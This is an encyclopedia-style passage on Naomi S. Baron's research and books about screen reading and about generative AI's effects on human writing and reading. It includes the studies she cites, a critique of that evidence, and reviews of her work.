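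Video gave a similar result in a study of fourth to sixth graders who used either videos or digital texts as sources for an essay. Both groups remembered equally well where their information had come from, but the readers made almost twice as many inferences in their essays. Baron does not want schools to give up audio or video. Audiobooks can encourage reluctant readers, especially boys, and a video of someone tossing pizza dough is more useful than written instructions.

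Her advice to schools is to choose print for sustained reading and to teach pupils how to read well on screens:

- Teachers can ask pupils how they read in each medium and discuss the answers with them.
- Pupils can compare their expected scores with their real ones, to see whether they are overconfident.
- Screen readers can write down key words and add notes of their own, since highlighting alone does little for learning.
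- Pages that readers turn one at a time seem to work better than scrolling.
- Schools can make time for print in class and use e-books to interest pupils who dislike reading.

She admits that hardly anyone has turned the research into tested classroom materials, so much of her advice is sensible inference from laboratory studies. She also asks schools to consider how they test reading. Studies in Norway, New Zealand and the United States found higher scores on paper than on screen. In the American study, the drop on screen was greatest for weak readers, pupils still learning English and those in special education.

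Her figures on classroom devices need more caution. In a 2019 national assessment, 40 percent of American fourth-graders who used a device in language arts for less than 30 minutes a day read at a proficient or advanced level, compared with 13 percent of those who used one for at least four hours. Baron warns that this is only a correlation, since schools may, for example, give struggling readers more practice on computers.

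### Less assigned reading

In "Doing the Reading" (2021), Baron and Mangen examined the decline in sustained reading of long texts, such as whole books or full articles. Earlier studies had suggested that American students completed only about 20 to 30 percent of the reading their instructors assigned. In one study, almost a third of students believed they could earn an A without doing the reading.

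Baron and Mangen surveyed university faculty in the United States and Norway who taught humanities and social sciences, fields where students traditionally read a great deal. They asked about the length and complexity of reading assignments and whether technology had affected them. Baron reports in *Negotiating How Much AI Reads for Us* that 49 percent of the American respondents were assigning less reading than in the past, and that 34 percent said this was because students were ignoring the assignments.

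Instructors may misremember how much they used to assign, but surveys of American high schools from two different times show a similar decline. According to Fortune (2026), 1,250 English teachers surveyed in 2024–25 assigned an average of 2.81 whole books a year, down from four in a comparable survey of 400 teachers in 2008–09. Baron and Mangen concluded from their exploratory survey that digital technology was contributing to the decline in universities, but they relied on instructors' judgements. An instructor who sees students skipping a book cannot easily tell whether the reason is a phone, a paid job or the price of the book.

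## Writing and reading by generative AI, 2022 to 2026

Baron began *Who Wrote This? How AI and the Lure of Efficiency Threaten Human Writing* early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. She finished it in mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. In Scientific American's *What Humans Lose When AI Writes for Us*, she calls adding something about the new chatbot "a no-brainer". She questioned ChatGPT about creativity, education and copyright, and quoted some of its answers in the book. She asked it twice whether it could hold the copyright in its own short stories, and it answered no the first time and yes the second. She could make changes until mid-March 2023, just as OpenAI announced GPT-4, and the book came out that September.

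New AI systems kept coming out while Baron was writing *Who Wrote This?*, but she explains in the book that her main questions stayed the same. She wanted to know which writing tasks people should share with AI, which they might give up altogether, and how they should decide.

American colleges did not always care much about writing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which draws on Baron's history of college writing, students took oral exams until the 1870s, and many were future ministers and lawyers who needed to speak well. Offices and advertisers then wanted people who could write fluently, and oral exams took too long as classes grew. This history makes school writing harder to defend today, because employers who can get copy from a chatbot may stop asking for writers. Baron defends writing mainly for its benefits to the writer.

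### Her case for writing unaided

Baron starts from an idea she had held since 1981, that writing makes people reflect. A writer puts down some thoughts, notices a gap or a contradiction, and revises. Someone who lets a chatbot produce the text loses that chance to find out what they think. In *Why Human Writing Is Worth Defending In the Age of ChatGPT*, Baron supports this with history and neuroscience. The classicist Eric Havelock argued that the spread of writing in ancient Greece made its philosophy possible, though Baron acknowledges that he has critics. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene found that adults who learned to read late in life gained grey and white matter density in brain areas used for reading. His result shows that becoming literate changes the brain, but not that a literate adult benefits from drafting every report. Baron's most direct evidence is authors' own reports,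 such as Joan Didion's remark that she wrote to find out what she was thinking.

Baron also thinks that even editing tools can weaken a writer's personal voice. She cites Harvard research in which people who used predictive texting chose fewer and less interesting words. Microsoft Editor once objected when she called the teenage chess player Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa "the new Indian wunderkind", and suggested "Native American" instead. She knew to ignore the advice, but a less confident writer might have taken it. In the book she describes Jennifer Lepp, a novelist who produced a new paranormal mystery every nine weeks with help from Sudowrite, a program built on GPT-3. Lepp first used it for brief descriptions and gradually let it do more, until she no longer dreamt about her characters and the text "didn't feel like mine anymore".

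Baron also argues that tools that save effort weaken the motive to practise. About a week after ChatGPT appeared, an organization of Norwegian language and literature teachers warned their government that students might let it do their thinking. Baron cites an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time people needed for a writing task and improved the results. It troubled her that 68 percent of participants submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited, which she calls "handing over the keys". But people may hand over a task set by researchers more readily than a letter to a friend, so the figure probably understates how much they care about their own writing.

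The last step is deskilling, losing an ability by leaving it to a tool. Baron compares writing to a foreign language, which fades without use. She used to ask her students what they knew when the internet was down, and now asks whether they could still write without a chatbot. In Sakkas (2025), *Will AI Bring the End of Reading?*, she adds that "skill loss" is the wrong term for children who have relied on AI from the start, because they never acquire the skill. This is the hardest part of her argument to test because researchers would need to follow the same people for years, and chatbots have not been widely used for long enough.

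### What young writers told her

For the book, Baron surveyed young adults in the United States and Europe about AI tools for editing and generating text. In *How ChatGPT robs students of motivation to write and think for themselves*, published in The Conversation, she reports that they appreciated help with spelling and word completion but also saw drawbacks. One thought that people who depend on predictive text would eventually lose their ability to spell. Another used it when "feeling particularly lazy", and a third said of messages written with it, "[I] don't feel I wrote it." Baron quotes these answers, which predate ChatGPT, without saying how many people gave similar ones.

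In 2022 she also asked 100 university students in the United States and 100 in Europe what they liked most and least about writing by hand and on a keyboard. According to The Education Hub, they said handwriting gave them time to think and made them feel more attached to their words. One student wrote that handwriting "leaves tracks in my mind". Baron recalls in a podcast interview, Children and Screens' *Reading and Writing Skills in the Age of AI*, that none of them said the best thing about typing was that it helped them think. They liked having internet access, correcting mistakes easily and producing a neater page. They complained that handwriting was slow and made their hands hurt. The answers closely resemble those in her surveys of print and screen reading and have the same limitation, since no one tested whether the students thought better when writing by hand.

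Professional writers have since reported a similar mix of AI use and concern. In *AI and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) surveyed 1,190 of them and found that 61 percent used AI tools and one in four used them every day. Eight in ten worried that AI was contributing to boring writing.

### Eloquence and voice

Baron told Quirk in 2023 that she did not expect GPT-4 to write like Shakespeare, Aeschylus or Joyce, because it had no experience of life. "At least so far," she added, "it lacks genuine eloquence." The book had some evidence for this from four professors who had graded assignments by people and by GPT-3 without knowing that any came from a machine. Most of GPT-3's essays passed, but one professor gave its creative writing a D+ and another gave it an F and advised it to "use your five senses".

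Her view of AI prose had changed by the end of 2025. She told Sakkas that readers in blind comparisons used to find the human texts more creative, but that in some newer experiments they often rated the AI texts higher. In American University's *Book-ish*, she concedes that some AI writing is "astoundingly good". Developers have also released far stronger models since GPT-4. Her hunch now looks wrong as a prediction about what ordinary readers would admire. It may still be right about the greatest literature, since blind comparisons between two texts cannot settle that question.

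Baron now gives more weight to a writer's purpose. When Sakkas asked whether AI writes with a purpose, as Joyce did, she said no, and added that companies build language models to produce useful text and make money. This defence of human writing doesn't depend on human writing being better, so a blind comparison can't refute it. Readers seem to care who wrote a text. Baron describes a study at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which people who believed that AI had written an email thought the sender was more rigid and less expressive. They found the message insincere even when a person had written it.

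Her point about voice now has better evidence than the remarks she collected. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit a language model's drafts to match their own style. Editing made the text feel more personal, but the model's stylistic habits often remained, according to the University of Maryland's *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026). People who let a chatbot write the first draft of a wedding vow, planning to make it sound like themselves later, may therefore succeed less than they think.

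### Uses she welcomes, and "domestication"

Baron does not want people to write everything themselves. The New Republic's *AI and the End of the Human Writer* describes how she ranks creativity on four levels. Adjusting a peach cobbler recipe at Thanksgiving is "mini c" creativity, and winning a ribbon for the cobbler at a county fair is "little c". "Pro C" covers professional work such as the Harry Potter books, and "Big C" is for Shakespeare. Most writing is far below the top of this scale. Few readers would feel a loss on learning that software had written an earnings report or an office memo, though the people who used to write them might lose their jobs.

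Baron is most enthusiastic about AI translation, because it lets people read documents they otherwise couldn't, though she thinks they may lose their reason to learn languages. She welcomes AI as a source of ideas and as an editor that teaches grammar, but is less keen on software that "simply mops up after the writer". In one experiment, she asked the chatbot Claude for three 200-word summaries of *King Lear*: one in very sophisticated vocabulary, one for a 12-year-old and one that was funny. She suggested that teachers could use the first to introduce difficult words and the second to make a hard text accessible. In *A Critical Eye on AI*, she also praises AI's promise for medicine, especially DeepMind's work on protein structure.

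Baron uses "domestication", a term from social science, for the process by which a new technology becomes an ordinary part of life, much as wolves became dogs. Personal computers went through it, and so did Wikipedia, which people once considered a dubious source. Spellcheck and autocomplete are now so familiar that few people think of them as AI. In 2023 Baron thought it was still unclear how far people would domesticate programs that write whole documents.

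The idea is in tension with her advice to make conscious choices about AI, because people seldom choose consciously whether to use a tool they have stopped noticing. Baron partly recognizes this. She argues that spellcheck and autocomplete prepared people to accept ChatGPT, and she told Children and Screens that AI is built so deeply into ordinary software that users do not always know it is there.

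### *Reader Bot*

After *Who Wrote This?*, Baron turned to how AI programs process text before they write, a step that most discussion of chatbots had skipped. She published *Reader Bot: What Happens When AI Reads and Why It Matters* in January 2026. People were already reading less, as her survey of faculty with Mangen had suggested. In Civil Beat's *AI Can Make Reading Books Feel Obsolete* (2025), Baron cites American figures showing that the share of eighth-graders who read for fun almost every day fell from 35 percent in 1984 to 14 percent in 2023. Chatbots could have contributed little to that decline, but she fears they will speed it up.

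Baron puts the word "read" in quotation marks when she applies it to AI. An early version of ChatGPT learned from about 300 billion words, while an automatic procedure corrected its wrong guesses. A model can infer from patterns in those words that a BMW is a kind of car without having seen one. A person who reads a novel thinks about it, connects it with other books and remembers their own experiences. Baron points out that two people will usually interpret the same book differently because "they've had different lives".

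Her explanation, however, blurs the difference between training a model and using it to read a new text. She often describes AI reading as working through a massive dataset, which is how a model first learns. When someone gives it a new report to summarize, it also processes the words of that report. Her description therefore fits a question about *King Lear*, which a model can answer from its training, better than a request to summarize yesterday's meeting. The mistake does little harm to her main argument, which is about what people miss by not reading.

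Baron traces reading shortcuts back to the summaries that the Royal Society of London began making of its scientific papers centuries ago. Older shortcuts left more for the reader to do. A student comparing *Huckleberry Finn* with *The Catcher in the Rye* could read a CliffsNotes study guide to each, but still had to make the comparison. AI tools can now do that too, and suggest clever questions to ask in class. Researchers who use AI to find and combine articles no longer judge for themselves what is relevant. Using AI to read also carries less stigma than using it to write. The Tribune's review *‘Reader Bot’ by Naomi S Baron* points out that people who use AI to write risk a charge of plagiarism, while those who use it to read face no such risk.

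Baron thinks a summary of fiction leaves out most of what matters. Readers of a coming-of-age novel can learn from the hero's struggles and may come to feel for people unlike themselves. In Literary Hub's *No Matter How Much Great Literature We Feed Into AI*, she examines the evidence that fiction builds empathy. In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano found that people who read literary fiction scored higher at identifying emotions from photographs of eyes. Many took this as proof that novels make readers more empathetic, but Castano called that "too much of a stretch". Baron accepts his caution but sides with Barack Obama and Pope Francis, who credit literature with teaching empathy. Their testimony deserves some respect, but people who were already empathetic may simply enjoy novels more.

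In *Negotiating How Much AI Reads for Us*, Baron calls using AI for some reading tasks, some of the time, "a principled choice". It can save labour, she says, for example by locating and summarizing scores of research papers. She sets no firm rule; for her, the choice depends on what the reader wants, so a summary may be enough for someone who needs only the plot. This is sensible advice for an experienced reader, but it is less useful to a 15-year-old, who can't know what a novel would have offered without reading it.

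### Evidence on mental effort

Baron supports her warnings about thinking mainly with two studies from 2025. In the first, seven researchers, six of them at Microsoft, asked people who regularly used AI at work how much critical thinking they did while using it. The respondents reported doing less. Baron sums up their answer as "precious little", which is stronger than the "self-reported reductions" in the study's title. The respondents may also have misjudged their own thinking, as students often misjudge their own comprehension.

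The second study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured brain activity. According to Time for Kids' *Brains vs. Bots*, the researchers divided 54 adults into three groups and asked each person to write several essays while wearing a cap fitted with electrodes. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google and the third used no tools. The group without tools showed the most brain activity, followed by the Google group and then the ChatGPT group. The groups ranked in the same order in their sense that the essays were their own.

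The study does not show that students harm their ability to think by using ChatGPT for schoolwork, although Time for Kids told its readers that it does. The study was small, with about 18 people in each group, and any tool that does part of a job should reduce the effort of doing it. To show harm, researchers would have to find that the ChatGPT users later thought or wrote worse without it. Students sense that AI changes how they write, and Baron goes too far when she says that "we now have the pictures to prove it". She was more careful in her article for Civil Beat, where she wrote that it was too soon to know the long-term effects.

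Some studies have found that writing improved after people gained access to AI. In *Do Students Who Rely on ChatGPT "Benefit"?*, Wexler describes a study by a team under Renshe Yu of more than a million pieces of student writing at a public university. The quality of the writing rose after ChatGPT appeared, especially among students from families that did not speak English. Wexler objects that students may simply have submitted ChatGPT's text without learning to write better. The objection is fair, but the result still conflicts with what Baron told Sakkas about recent experiments, that essays got worse the more heavily people relied on AI, as does the experiment by Noy and Zhang that she cites herself. AI may improve a routine piece of writing but worsen an essay that requires the writer to find and judge sources.

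None of these studies tested what happens to people's reading when AI reads for them. Baron acknowledges that most of the research so far concerns writing or AI use in general, so the central warning of *Reader Bot* is an inference from that research. The inference is plausible, since people who stop practising a skill usually get worse at it.

### Reviews

The harshest review of *Who Wrote This?* came from Luke Munn, who studies language models. He complained of "a morass of truisms, historical anecdotes, and wiki-like summaries of research studies", broken into sections that are sometimes only a paragraph long. He thought Baron repeated the hype about what AI could do and then dismissed the idea that it could think or express itself, without examining either position. He was more interested in people's tendency to treat a chatbot as someone who listens to them, whether or not it is intelligent.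 Munn also found it hard to locate an argument in the book, though Baron's articles contain one that is easier to follow than his description of the book would suggest.

Other reviewers liked the book's breadth, which Munn had objected to. The library journal *CHOICE* highly recommended the book for its thorough coverage and "balanced and well-informed perspective". In the *Wall Street Journal*, Dominic Green described Baron as "calm, empathetic and desperate to find a bright side", like a doctor who has to deliver a terminal diagnosis.

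*Reader Bot* had a similar reception. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer (2025) found it "thoughtful yet unfocused", liking the sections on how organizations already use AI to assess college admissions essays and Hollywood scripts but wanting less trivia, such as the fact that Hitler and Eisenhower were both avid readers. Dabbene, reviewing the book for *Foreword*, called it "erudite and even-handed" and thought the historical material added interest. One of his examples is its discussion of aviation, where automation has improved results but also created new dangers as people rely on it more.

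Publishers Weekly also said that Baron "resists catastrophizing". She writes about what people may stop doing for themselves, and has not set out a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. When Sakkas asked her about the future, Baron mentioned the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wondered how many people took him seriously, and said it might take a major accident before they did. She then talked about loneliness.
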